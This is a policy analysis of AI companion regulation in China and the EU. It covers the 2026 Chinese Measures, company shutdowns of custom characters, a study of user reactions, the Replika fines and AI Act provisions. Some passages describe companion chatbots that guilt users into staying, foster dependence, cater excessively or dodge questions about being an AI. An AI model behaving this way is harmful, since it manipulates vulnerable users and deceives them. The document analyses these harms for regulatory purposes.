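If a user shows extreme emotion, the chatbot must respond with calming messages and encourage them to seek help. If the user is clearly in a life-threatening situation, such as attempting suicide or self-harm, the provider must intervene, for example by offering assistance, and promptly call the user's guardian or emergency contact. The same duty applies if the user has suffered or is about to suffer a major financial loss. For example, if a user tells her companion that she is about to wire her savings to a man she met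 online, the provider may have to call her guardian or emergency contact.

Bringing in a real person is a much stronger response than showing a hotline number and could save lives, but it could also go wrong. A man in despair over his marriage may have named his wife as his emergency contact when he registered. Someone who turned to a companion because they had nobody else may have no useful number to give. Article 13 requires providers to protect users' privacy when they intervene, but gives no guidance on when an adult's wish for secrecy should prevail. Xin Yanyan, a researcher at a Fudan University center for AI governance, raises this problem in Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) and expects the balance between autonomy and protection to need continual adjustment in practice.

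### Children and teenagers

The firmest rule in the Measures, in Article 14, bars anyone from offering a minor a virtual relative, a virtual partner or another virtual intimate relationship, even if the parents agree. Among minors, only those under 14 need a parent's or guardian's consent to use other companion services.

Providers must also build a minor mode with time limits and regular reminders of reality. Parents must be able to receive safety alerts, see a summary of how their child uses the service, block particular characters and limit spending. Parents don't see the conversations themselves, which leaves teenagers some privacy.

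The provider must take effective measures to identify minors. When it identifies one, it must switch the account to minor mode or take other measures that national rules allow, and give the user a way to appeal. This removes the advantage SB 243 gives companies that avoid learning their users' ages. But the Measures do not prescribe a method for identifying minors, and an adult wrongly classified as a minor will probably have to hand over more personal data to correct the mistake.

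The ban on intimate relationships clearly rules out a girlfriend character for a 16-year-old. It may not cover a "best friend" who talks to him every night, keeps his secrets and claims to have missed him, because people don't usually call friendship an intimate relationship. Yet such a friend may be just as hard to give up. Sun Hongyan of the China Youth and Children Research Center led a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 schoolchildren, which found that nearly half turned to AI when something was troubling them. Sun attributes the appeal to instant replies and unconditional acceptance, which a virtual friend can also provide. If the friend is allowed, the other rules for minors and the general ban on inducing dependence still apply.

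### Conversation data

Article 16 requires providers to protect conversations with measures such as encryption and access controls. Providers may not share these conversations with third parties unless the law provides otherwise or the person entitled to the data clearly agrees. Users can copy and delete their chat history.

A provider also needs the user's separate consent before it trains a model on conversations that contain sensitive personal information, unless a law or regulation provides otherwise. A general clause in the terms of service is not enough, according to the law professor Zhang Li in 法治日报's *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法》施行 “机械陪伴者”如何通过伦理安全关* (2026). Chinese law treats all personal information about children under 14 as sensitive. For older users, whether the information is sensitive depends on what they say. A Conversation about a depression diagnosis probably qualifies, unlike one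 about a favorite film. Since a user may discuss both in the same evening, a provider must either reliably separate sensitive conversations from the rest or ask for consent to use everything.

### Assessments, app stores and fines

Article 22 requires a provider to carry out a safety assessment and send the report to the provincial internet regulator when it launches a companion service or adds companion functions. It must do so again if new technology changes the service significantly, if the service may endanger national security or the public interest, or if the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Even small companies need an assessment when they launch a new service. The user thresholds matter more for apps that were already running when the Measures took effect, because a small app that adds nothing new may not need an assessment until the regulator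 asks for one.

The report must cover safeguards, training data, crisis handling, users' ages and time spent, protections for minors and older people, complaints, and the correction of earlier problems. Provincial regulators review the reports once a year, mostly on paper, and can inspect companies on site. Companies must report how long people use their companions, but Just Security notes that emotional dependence is not a separate item.

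Article 25 also requires app stores to verify a companion app's safety assessment and official filings, and to refuse, suspend or remove apps that break the rules. Removal would hurt most companies far more than a fine.

The fines are small, and the main threat to providers is that a regulator can close a service without going to court first. Article 30 applies the penalties in other laws where they exist. Otherwise, regulators can issue a warning, order corrections and suspend new registrations. If the provider refuses to comply or the case is serious, they order it to stop the service and can add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The maximum rises to 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, for violations that endanger life or health and have harmful consequences. New York's law allows that much for two days of violation.

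The Measures give users a right to complain to the provider, which must handle complaints promptly and report the outcome, but they do not give users a right to sue. A user whose data a company has misused may have a stronger case under the privacy law because, as Zhang Li explains, the company has to prove that it was not at fault.

### What changed after the consultation

The draft and the final version both have 32 articles, but they differ on most of the points that matter to users.

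| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final version, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any emotional interaction with a service that imitates a human personality | Only sustained emotional interaction, with exemptions for tools that involve none |
| Excessive catering | Not mentioned | Forbidden |
| Suicidal users | A human takes over the conversation and the provider calls a contact | The provider intervenes and calls a contact |
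| Minors | Companionship allowed with a guardian's consent | No virtual relatives or partners; consent for other services only under 14 |
| Older users | No imitation of their relatives or other specific people close to them | Guidance, warnings and help with queries |
| Training on conversations | Separate consent for all interaction data | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
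| After two hours | Reminder to pause | Reminder to watch the time, repeated every two hours |
| Fines set by the rules themselves | None | Up to 200,000 yuan |

The most serious change for users in danger is the loss of the human takeover. The draft required a person to replace the chatbot once a user explicitly said they were going to kill themselves. The final version lets the chatbot continue while the provider contacts the family. Cost was probably one reason, since a large service would have needed trained staff throughout the night. Privacy may have been another, because an employee cannot take over a conversation without reading it. But these objections could also have justified narrowing the duty instead of removing it, for example by requiring providers to transfer the user to an existing crisis line.

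The rules on dependence changed less visibly. The draft required providers to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and to intervene when they found addiction. It also made compliance with this duty part of the safety assessment. The final version drops both requirements. Providers must still be able to warn about dependence and must show a pop-up when they discover it, but a provider that measures dependence badly will discover few cases that require one.

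The final measures dropped a protection for older people. The draft would have stopped a company from offering an 80-year-old widow a chatbot that imitates her son or late husband, but the final version does not specifically forbid this. Imitating a son could help a fraudster, but some widows would find comfort in hearing a familiar voice, and a ban would have taken that choice away from all of them. The government also wants companion services for older people to grow. Separate draft rules on digital virtual humans, on which the regulator took comments until 6 May 2026, would partly fill the gap. According to 段 and colleagues, they regulate the use of a person's face and voice and protect the interests of the dead.

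On training data, the industry got much of what it wanted. Geopolitechs reported that nearly all consumer AI products in China trained on users' conversations by default and let users opt out, and warned that requiring separate consent would make such data almost impossible to obtain. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, also expected the draft to burden companies significantly. The final version lets companies keep training by default on non-sensitive data, subject to other laws.

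Under the April measures, a 17-year-old cannot have a virtual boyfriend even with a parent's consent, but no longer needs consent for a companion that is not intimate. The measures also dropped the draft's right for parents to have a child's chat history deleted. Geopolitechs had criticized that right, giving the example of a 16-year-old who has confided in a companion for years and whose parents erase everything with one email. The criticism was sound, because deleting the record would not treat the dependence and would teach the teenager to hide the next companion better.

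The draft required providers to report to the authorities any user who posed a major safety risk. The final version contains no such general duty. It requires providers to limit functions or stop the service when the service itself poses a major risk, and to keep records.

### Objections to vague terms

Geopolitechs and lawyers at Han Kun had both pointed out that the draft left "emotional interaction" undefined. The five departments addressed this in the final version by adding the word "sustained" and the list of exemptions, but they did not specify how many conversations, over how long a time, make an interaction sustained. They also left "excessive" catering and "dependence" undefined.

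董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, a law article in Sun Yat-sen University's journal, ask for a general definition combined with a list of examples. They also criticize the Measures for leaving it unclear who counts as a provider. The draft defined providers as organizations or individuals that use AI to offer such services, but the final version doesn't define them. One company may train a companion's model, another may run the app, and a student may invent the character. If that character is a jealous boyfriend who tells users to drop their friends, the platform is the obvious party to hold responsible, but the text does not rule out holding the student responsible. 董 and 汪 would give direct and indirect providers different duties.

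Their other main objection is that the Measures base special protection for vulnerable users on age alone, giving it to minors and older people. A healthy 70-year-old is entitled to extra guidance, while a severely depressed 30-year-old gets only the general protections until a crisis begins. 董 and 汪 propose taking mental state into account. That would direct help to people who need it more, but providers would have to judge users' mental health from their conversations, which are the kind of intimate data the Measures try to protect.

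Xin asks for principles that engineers can build into a product and auditors can check. Yao warns that a pop-up and a mode for minors do not prove that a company has done its duty, because the product may still be designed to keep users talking. Both concerns are justified. A company can show a regulator a screenshot of its two-hour reminder, but "not excessive" is hard to demonstrate. Without further guidance, companies are likely to put more effort into the reminder than into meeting that standard.

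Broad terms make it harder for companies to swap a banned tactic for a permitted one. But they also create uncertainty, and a cautious company may remove harmless features along with harmful ones. How well broad terms work depends on the regulator's willingness to explain its decisions.

Fan Kefeng, vice president of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, came closest to giving an official reply on the day the Measures took effect. In 郭's report, Fan accepted that regulators still need to work out detailed supervisory measures and supporting standards, and encouraged companies to test their products in a "sandbox", a controlled environment that the government is promoting. He did not define any of the disputed terms.

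## What happened when China's rules took effect

Three large Chinese AI assistants closed their custom characters around the time the Interim Measures took effect on 15 July 2026. Chinese companies call these characters agents (智能体). On Doubao, an assistant from TikTok's owner ByteDance, users could give an agent a name, a role and a voice, or clone their own voice for it. People made tutors, boyfriends, pets and copies of dead relatives. Apps built for companionship mostly stayed open and changed their rules for minors.

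### Closures and adaptations

Tencent acted first, retiring the agents on its Yuanbao assistant on 30 June. Doubao announced on 3 July that its agents would stop on 15 July, giving users twelve days' notice. Alibaba's Qianwen (Qwen) followed on 4 July. According to The Next Web's *ByteDance and Alibaba kill custom AI companions as China’s new rules bite* (2026), Qianwen gave 10 July as the end date for humanlike and user-created agents and 15 July for its other agent functions. In *When AI Companions Disappear*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the companies' notices but could not establish whether Qianwen closed in two stages or changed its date. Qianwen users had six days' notice if the 10 July date held.

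The companies also treated old conversations differently, according to the notices that Yuan and colleagues collected.

| Service | Agents closed | Access to old conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao | 30 June | Ended at closure; users had to copy or screenshot them beforehand |
| Doubao | 15 July | Users could view and save them in the app until 15 October |
| Qianwen | 10 or 15 July | Ended at closure; users had to copy, screenshot or export them beforehand |

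TechNode's *ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen to shut down AI agent features* (2026) gives the October date for both Doubao and Qianwen, but the other two accounts give it only for Doubao. Doubao's notice suggested taking screenshots or exporting text, but one user reported that the app had no export option. Saving 700,000 words of messages would take 1,400 screenshots at 500 words per screen.

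Maoxiang, ByteDance's separate companion app, continued to let people create characters. In its notice, Doubao referred users there to make new agents but didn't promise to transfer their old ones. Maoxiang restricted chats in its mode for minors and showed reminders after two hours. Xingye's mode for minors asked for a guardian's details, offered fewer characters and closed between 22:00 and 06:00. On 13 July, Zhumengdao announced better protection for minors, a review of existing content and clearer AI labels.

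Adults also had to hand over more data. 钟 found that EVE and MoMood asked anyone who claimed to be 18 for a name, an identity card number and an emergency contact's phone number. MoMood had suspended its entire service on 21 May to prepare. Southern Metropolis Daily's *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026) reports that in a test on 14 July, MoMood let under-18s choose only characters for English practice or emotional guidance. But compliance was uneven. The same article reports that another app, 喵呜小手机, had added identity checks but still listed many sexualized characters after 15 July, some with a stated age of 16.

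### What the rules required and what companies chose

The Measures did not order anyone to close custom agents. They forbid virtual partners and relatives for minors but not for adults. Huang Wenhong, a researcher at an electronics and software institute, told 科技日报 that the rules put safety limits on custom agents but did not stop them. Companies therefore made their own decisions to close the feature for everyone, and they chose the closing date and how long users had to save their conversations. The Measures require advance notice when a service ends but set no minimum period, and they were not yet in force when Yuanbao closed its agents. They also require time limits for minors but do not specify the night hours that Xingye chose.

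The companies said little about their reasons. Doubao's notice cited "product function adjustments", and neither ByteDance nor Alibaba answered Caixin's questions for *Alibaba, ByteDance Pull Persona Chatbots as China Tightens AI Rules* (2026). *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* (Lv, 2026) reports that both companies cited uncertainty about the rules. The timing makes it very likely that the rules played a part, but it doesn't show how large a part.

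Zhang Linghan, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, gave Southern Metropolis Daily a plausible explanation. Platforms host too many user-made agents to check which have turned from tools into companions, so shutting off access was safer.

Tian Feng, a commentator who heads an AI research institute, stressed the cost of keeping companions inside large assistants. These assistants easily have enough users to trigger a safety assessment, and the companies that run them would be responsible for whatever users create. A company that earns its money from productivity tools can remove that risk cheaply by moving companions into a separate app.

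A specialist app cannot do the same, because it would have almost nothing to sell without companions. But it can ask every user for an emergency contact without surprising people who came for other kinds of help. These are inferences from the companies' business models, but they fit ByteDance's decision to close agents on Doubao and keep them on Maoxiang. Some users suspected that ByteDance wanted to push them from a free feature to a product that makes money, which may also be true.

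At least one company promised more than the Measures require. UBTECH, a robot maker, launched humanlike companion robots on 30 June at prices from 119,800 yuan, about $17,000. It told Southern Metropolis Daily that they were for adults and offered companionship, "not a boyfriend, girlfriend or partner". The Measures do not prohibit companies from selling adults robots as romantic partners.

### Enforcement since July

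The Cyberspace Administration of China leads enforcement. On 20 July, five days after the Measures took effect, it announced a campaign whose targets included AI software with unsuitable characters and suggestive or vulgar output. In a May investigation, Southern Metropolis Daily reporters had found youth modes that users could skip with one tap and apps that charged to unlock intimate scenes.

The clearest case of a companion app being removed came before the Measures applied. After the investigation, the internet regulator in Hangzhou's Yuhang district had one of the apps, EchoMe, withdrawn for changes. It had not returned by 21 July. Shanghai's regulator said in June that it was giving more guidance to local companion services, and in July that it had passed the newspaper's findings to the department responsible for AI. Officials in both cities could act under existing rules.

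Much larger numbers come from a general campaign against AI misuse that began in April. In *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), the Cyberspace Administration reported action against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products. It published that figure on 6 July, before the Measures took effect, so none of that action was taken under them. Tian attributed 14,000 agent removals to Shanghai alone, but he probably mistook the national total for a local one.

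In the campaign's second phase, Shanghai platforms had removed over 1.74 million items and acted against more than 4,200 accounts by 28 July, according to Jiemian's *上海深入整治AI应用乱象，严防技术滥用侵害未成年人* (2026). Those totals cover seven problems, from junk content to fake accounts, and do not separate out cases involving companion AI. None of these reports links a fine to the Measures or gives the number of safety assessments companies have filed.

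Lv reported on 6 July, nine days before the deadline, that regulators had not released specific standards or implementation plans. Fan Kefeng acknowledged that supporting standards were still unfinished when the Measures took effect. A company that had to decide in early July therefore knew its general duties but had no test for showing that it met them. That made shutting down the feature more attractive, especially for companies that could do without it.

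### How users on RedNote reacted

RedNote, or Xiaohongshu, is a Chinese social network where people share pictures with long captions and discuss them in threads. Yuan and colleagues collected its public posts from 10 April, when the government issued the Measures, to 10 August. They paired five search terms about the event with eleven about companionship, particular apps or responses to the closures. After discarding videos and unusable records, they had 4,035 posts.

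The researchers then used a language model, run on their own infrastructure, to filter out irrelevant posts, which left 1,556. Two of them checked the model by labeling 200 posts by hand. It matched their agreed labels on 94.5% of these posts and missed 6 of the 80 relevant ones.

The researchers drew 120 of these posts at random, with quotas for long and short posts, busy and quiet threads, and the periods before, during and after the closures. By the time they collected the discussions, 31 of the posts had disappeared, including 14 of the 34 from after the closures. The final sample had 89 posts, with 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies.

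The team analyzed the threads by hand rather than with the model. The first author drafted a set of codes, or labels for what a contribution was about, and refined it with the team on 59 threads. Two coders then independently applied it to the other 30. Their agreement averaged 0.85 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when coders agree perfectly. The team grouped the final 21 codes into five themes. To protect users, the paper prints translated paraphrases of what they wrote.

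1. **Saving the companion.** Some users kept their original account in case the company restored the character. Others moved its description and chat history to another app, or rebuilt it with a model they ran themselves or reached through a paid connection. When one person recommended rebuilding locally, another replied that they had no computer.
2. **Deciding whether it was still the same companion.** One user found that conversation flowed naturally after the move and that old details were still there. Another's companion referred to events that had never happened, and a third felt they had lost their lover for a second time.
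3. **Assigning blame.** Some users blamed the regulators and compared the platforms to examinees who had too little time to finish a test. Others pointed out that Maoxiang was still open and concluded that ByteDance had closed Doubao's agents for commercial reasons. Critics of that argument replied that Maoxiang was a different kind of service with different safeguards.
4. **Disputing who should govern these relationships.** Users objected that the same restriction hit adults and children, casual users and people who had nobody else. Many supported some limits, and their proposals included identity checks, reasonable fees, time reminders and longer notice.
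5. **Helping one another and arguing about tactics.** Volunteers shared export tools and sorted strangers' chat histories. Some Doubao users wanted to punish ByteDance with bad reviews of Maoxiang, whose own users objected that they were attached to their companions too.

The study cannot show how common any of these reactions were, because the researchers chose posts for variety from one network, and people who were not bothered by the closures had little reason to post. Some commenters may never have had a companion. The study also cannot establish that the Measures caused a particular withdrawal, because it records only what users believed about the companies' motives. It did not measure mental health, and it ended two months before Doubao's October cutoff.

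The study is still useful for judging one legal protection, the Measures' requirement that users be able to copy their chat history. Several people in the study had that history and still did not recognize the companion they rebuilt from it. A character also depends on the underlying model and how the app retrieves memories, and users cannot download either from a closed service.

### The adults' objection and the case for the rules

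*Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (Fu, 2026) describes Li Linlin, aged 24, who had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years. Li cried for days after losing him and never got to say goodbye. Users in this position object that adults lost their partners because of a ban the state wrote for children. If the aim was to protect minors, companies could have checked users' ages, as EVE and MoMood did.

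The Measures do allow an adult to have a virtual boyfriend, but that doesn't necessarily mean companies could have carried on unchanged. The ban on excessively catering to users and inducing dependence protects adults too. A virtual boyfriend who remembers everything and always agrees might violate it, and a company with millions of user-made characters couldn't know which of them did.

Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer, suspects that the government wants women to have children instead of AI partners, and Fu says many Chinese people share this suspicion. The text of the rules offers little support for it, since they forbid virtual partners only to minors and leave them legal for adult women.

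Supporters of the rules point first to children. 钟 describes a mother whose son began chatting with an AI before he started school. He talked to it late into the night, lost interest in playing outside and grew irritable. Once he got angry when another parent warned him that he was standing at the edge of a step. His mother blamed the AI for always going along with him. The education professor Yao Rong argues that young people need real relationships to learn to accept disagreement and refusal. One family's story can't show that the AI caused the change, but it illustrates a harm that a hotline number or an AI label would not prevent.

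For adults, the case rests more on how the products work. Xin Yanyan, the Fudan researcher, told Legal Affairs Reference that constant affirmation can weaken people's ability to reflect on themselves and draw them into a closed loop with the software. Meanwhile, they give the company intimate data for free. Yolanda Ma, an AI governance expert whom Fu interviewed, sees the rules as part of a Chinese tradition of acting before a problem grows, and mentions suicides in the United States. Acting before there is firm evidence may protect some users who would otherwise be helped too late, but it risks removing support from people who were doing well with it.

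Li's grief doesn't settle the question, because people also grieve for friends who were good for them. It does show that a sudden ending can hurt users, which the Measures barely address. They forbid companions from trying to keep users from logging off, but they let a company end a two-year relationship with a few days' notice. Yuan and colleagues propose complete exports, time to retrieve records and, where feasible, read-only access after a service closes. The government could require all three without giving children more access to virtual partners.

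## The European Union: a duty to disclose and a ban on harmful manipulation

Italy acted against a companion app more than three years before China's Measures took effect, under a law that does not mention chatbots. In February 2023 its data protection authority, the Garante, suspended Replika in the country over "specific risks to children", according to *Italy's data watchdog fines AI company Replika's developer $5.6 million*. The Garante's press release *Il Garante sanziona la società che gestisce il chatbot “Replika”* (2025) lists a second order from June 2023 and a third from 10 April 2025, which fined Luka, the San Francisco company behind the app, €5 million.

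The legal basis was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It requires a company to have a legal ground, such as consent or a contract, for every use it makes of personal data. According to datepersonale.md's *Administrative fine of 5 million euros*, Luka had not identified one up to the day of the suspension, and its privacy policy was deficient. Luka said minors could not use Replika but never checked users' ages, at registration or later. The European Data Protection Board's *AI: the Italian Supervisory Authority fines company behind chatbot “Replika”* lists all the infringements, including breaches of the duties to collect no more data than necessary and to build data protection into a service from the start.

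After the suspension, Luka introduced an age check, but the Garante tested it and found that it still had several flaws. Luka also removed erotic role-play from Replika in early 2023, though the timing doesn't prove that the Italian order caused the removal. *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026), a paper from the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, recounts that users mourned as if they had lost a partner and that the company then reversed its decision.

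Luka has challenged the fine in court. The Garante also opened a separate inquiry into how the company trained the language model behind Replika, as PYMNTS reported.

The case shows that a privacy regulator can quickly stop a companion app when the company has neglected basic data protection requirements. But every infringement concerned data. If Luka had established a legal ground for processing personal data, published a clear privacy policy and used a working age check, the GDPR articles in the decision would not have stopped its characters from flattering adults or begging them to stay.

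### Article 50(1): who has to tell whom

The AI Act applies directly in every EU country. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. Two weeks before that date, the European Commission, the EU's executive, published its interpretation of the article in *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national regulators are likely to start from them.

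A provider is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it in the EU under its own name. This applies even if the service is free or the company is based elsewhere, so Luka, which is in San Francisco, has to comply. A student who invents a character for fun has no duties under the Act, because it exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. The company that offers the system remains responsible. The Chinese Measures are less clear on this point.

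Direct interaction means a two-way exchange. The human does not have to start it, so a message that a companion sends unprompted counts. The European Commission's examples include AI companions and robotic pets. Simple rule-based replies fall outside the Act.

Providers can choose how to inform people. A greeting that identifies the chatbot as an AI would be enough, as would a banner near the text box. The Commission suggests adding a permanent label where the risks justify it. It is not enough to disclose the AI only in the terms of service, call the product an "assistant", or mention that it uses a large language model without explaining what that means for the user. If children are likely to use the system, they must be able to understand the notice.

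The provider can leave out the notice if the AI is obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". This wording resembles the reasonable-person test in California's SB 243, but the European Commission reads the exception much more narrowly. There must be almost no doubt that the user is dealing with an AI, and the provider has to consider everyone likely to use the product. The provider cannot rely on the exception if the product is open to the general public, including children and older people for whom the AI is less obvious. The exception covers characters in a single-player video game and a coding assistant available only to professional developers.

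The retired Replika user in Fresno, who gets no notice under SB 243, would get one if he lived in Lisbon. The European Commission also expects a system to disclose that it is an AI whenever a user asks about its nature or the conversation suggests that the user is confused. If he asked the character whether it was real, "As real as you are" would not be an adequate answer. This settles the question that California's law leaves open, unless a court disagrees.

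### How often a companion has to repeat the notice

The European Commission says one prominent notice before the first interaction is enough for most systems. But later in the same document it asks for at least one notice at the start of each session, so a cautious provider will show one every time the user opens the app.

The Commission says periodic reminders are "likely to be necessary" where users may form emotional attachments or dependencies, and it names AI companions as the example. It says the same about systems that talk to children, and about long conversations in which users may be in distress or at risk of behavior resembling addiction.

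The guidelines set no interval for reminders, however. New York requires one every three hours and China every two, while a European provider that shows one a week could claim to have complied. The Commission also warns that people stop noticing messages that appear too often. The warning is sensible, but companies that want to avoid reminders could use it to justify showing very few.

Older companion apps had to comply with Article 50(1) on the same day as newer ones. The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, gave existing products a short extension only for Article 50(2), which requires providers to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. That extension ended on 2 December 2026, so the selfies that older companions send now need these marks too.

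### A chatbot that makes the user feel guilty for leaving

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain uses of AI. According to *Prohibited practices*, a page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, the article has applied since 2 February 2025, and regulators have to judge each case on its facts. Two of the bans matter for companions. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulation of anyone, and Article 5(1)(b) covers exploitation of people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation.

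Suppose a woman in Lyon tells her AI companion every night that she is going to bed. It replies that she always leaves and that it will be alone in the dark until morning. She feels guilty and stays for another hour. Some users report similar experiences. Knox and colleagues cite research on Replika users who felt "guilt and shame" about abandoning a companion, and a report of companions that described themselves as hurt or afraid when users abandoned them.

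To breach Article 5(1)(a), the chatbot must first use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The woman reads every word of the plea, so it is not subliminal, but it could well be manipulative. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* apply that term to techniques that are designed, or objectively aim, to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, often through a psychological weakness. The ban can apply even if she notices what the chatbot is doing but cannot resist it. The plea may also be deceptive, because no one will be sitting alone in the dark. A notice that she is talking to an AI makes deception less likely, but the Commission accepts that people can sometimes still be deceived.

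Interpretations differ on how much a regulator must prove about the company's state of mind. Goutbeek argues that showing purposeful manipulation requires proof of intent, which is hard to find when a model learned the behavior in training rather than being programmed to do it. The European Commission interprets the ban as covering systems that learn manipulative techniques from training data or user feedback, even if no human intended this. But it exempts "merely incidental" manipulation if the company took suitable precautions against serious harm.

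If the Commission is right, a regulator would need to show that the pleas are a pattern and that the company did too little about them. It would be very strong evidence if the company had tested how much longer users stay after a plea and then kept the plea. If a court read "purposefully" more literally, as Goutbeek does, the regulator might need evidence that somebody asked for the pleas, such as an email.

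The second element is a material distortion of behavior. The technique must considerably reduce the user's ability to make an informed decision, so that she does something she would not otherwise have done. The woman stayed up when she wanted to sleep, but a company would reply that people often linger because a friend looks disappointed. Persuasion that appeals to emotion is legal if it is open and leaves people free to choose. One extra hour probably doesn't meet the test. The case would be stronger if she had tried for weeks to stop at eleven and the pleas had kept her up until two.

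Regulators normally ask how an average member of the affected group would react. That standard suits an advertisement that everyone sees better than a companion that has learned what makes a particular user feel guilty, so the European Commission allows regulators to consider how the individual would react when the manipulation is highly personalized. They can also act before a system has distorted anyone's behavior, as long as it is capable of doing so.

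The third element, significant harm, is the hardest to prove. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and it must have happened or be reasonably likely. Regulators should consider how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed and how vulnerable the person is. They can also add up small effects over time, so months of insomnia and withdrawal from friends might count even though a few nights of poor sleep would not.

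The European Commission gives one example of a companion that can fall under the ban and one that remains legal. The first uses humanlike features and emotional cues to make users dependent, encourages behavior resembling addiction and may cause serious psychological harm, such as suicidal behavior. The second is also humanlike and responds to users' emotions so that they use it more, but it is not likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment. The two products might look identical in a screenshot, and a regulator could distinguish them only with evidence of how they affect their users.

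There must also be a plausible link between the technique and the harm. Companies are not responsible for outside factors they could not foresee or control. Many people turn to a companion app because they are already lonely or depressed. If the woman's health got worse after a divorce, the provider would blame the divorce. The court would have to separate the app's effect from the divorce's, probably without a controlled study of the app.

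A single guilt-inducing reply is therefore very unlikely to breach Article 5(1)(a), and a screenshot alone will not prove a breach. A persistent pattern that makes people ill could breach it. The European ban carries far larger fines than China's rule against holding users who ask to leave, but the Chinese rule is much simpler to apply because it does not depend on harm.

### Children and other vulnerable users

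If the user is 13, Article 5(1)(b) makes the regulator's task easier. It still requires a material distortion of behavior and significant harm, but the regulator does not have to show that the child's ability to make an informed decision was impaired, because the law assumes children are less able to protect themselves. The European Commission also recommends a precautionary approach when the extent of the harm is uncertain. It says a humanlike system that simulates emotions can exploit children by fostering unhealthy attachment, manipulating how long they use it and distorting their idea of human relationships. A companion that tells a 13-year-old every night that it will be lonely without him fits this description well.

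Another of the Commission's examples is a game that uses AI to give each child personalized, unpredictable rewards so that they play compulsively. California deleted its restriction on unpredictable rewards from SB 243, so the EU goes further here, at least for children who suffer serious harm. However, the ban applies only to AI systems, and a slot machine inside a companion app might not count as one if a programmer fixed its odds in advance.

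Among adults, Article 5(1)(b) protects people with disabilities, including long-term mental impairments. Someone with chronic severe depression could qualify, whereas China's extra protections depend on age alone. Loneliness does not qualify, because anyone can be lonely and it is not a social or economic situation under the Act. Lonely adults without a disability may be the customers companion app companies most want to reach, but they have to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

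### Whether a companion counts as high-risk

The AI Act also has a category of high-risk systems, which are legal if their providers manage risks, control data quality and allow for human oversight. Goutbeek points out that companions are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. If they were, these duties could matter more than the bans, because a company would have to look for harm before a regulator proved any.

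Some companions may be on the Act's high-risk list because they recognize emotions. The list covers emotion recognition systems, except those the Act bans at work and in schools, and the European Commission confirms that it includes even systems people use privately at home. But the Act's definition covers only systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. A companion that infers from a user's trembling voice that she is sad would probably qualify, but one that infers it from the typed message "I've been crying all day" would not, because typed words are not biometric data.

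This makes the category a poor fit for companions. It excludes a text-only character that someone has talked to for three years and that remembers details of her life, but it may include a new voice app that nobody is attached to. A company could also avoid the category by turning off tone analysis and having the model work from a transcript. The user might not notice the difference, and the attachment would probably be just as strong.

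The high-risk duties do not apply yet. On 7 May 2026, the EU's institutions agreed on the Digital Omnibus, which moved the deadline to 2 December 2027, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act's Article 50 Transparency Guidelines*. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendments have been in force since 27 July and that the deadline for some other high-risk systems is 2 August 2028. Emotion recognition systems have the earlier deadline. Until then, a company that uses one on people only has to tell them about it, under Article 50(3).

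### Fines and enforcement

A company that breaches Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limits for Article 5 are €35 million or 7%. For small and medium-sized companies, including startups, the maximum is the lower of the two figures.

That exception matters because many companion apps come from small companies. A startup with a turnover of €20 million could be fined at most €600,000 for failing to tell users that they are talking to an AI, and at most €1.4 million for illegal manipulation. Both amounts are well below Luka's fine under the GDPR. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the limits would be €300 million and €700 million.

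National market surveillance authorities enforce most of these rules. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, which should include ChatGPT. A national authority would supervise a companion app built on another company's model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls this enforcement structure highly fragmented. Anyone can lodge a complaint, even if the system has not affected them, so a parents' group could report an app without showing that it had harmed a child.

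### Whether existing law is enough

The best argument that Europe needs no companion law rests on consumer protection. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive practices and, as the European Commission notes, has no threshold of significant harm. A regulator need only show that a practice is likely to make an average consumer make a decision about a purchase or service that they would not otherwise have made. If Nomi pleads with a user who is canceling a subscription, the regulator can use the directive without proving significant harm, which is the most difficult part of Article 5 of the AI Act.

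The Consumer Rights Directive may also require a company to tell customers before they sign up that a companion is an AI, even when that is obvious. The GDPR covers intimate data, and Article 5 of the AI Act covers the worst manipulation. Together, these laws leave few of the harms that worry lawmakers entirely legal in Europe. A new law could duplicate these rules and give companies more paperwork without making it any easier to find out what their chatbots say.

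Goutbeek agrees that the principles are right but thinks they will be hard to enforce, because the conversations are private and some failures appear only after months of use. A model trained mostly on English may be less safe in some of the EU's other 23 official languages, and a regulator testing it in English would miss this. The Commission's 2024 review found that consumer law was not clear or effective enough against addictive design.

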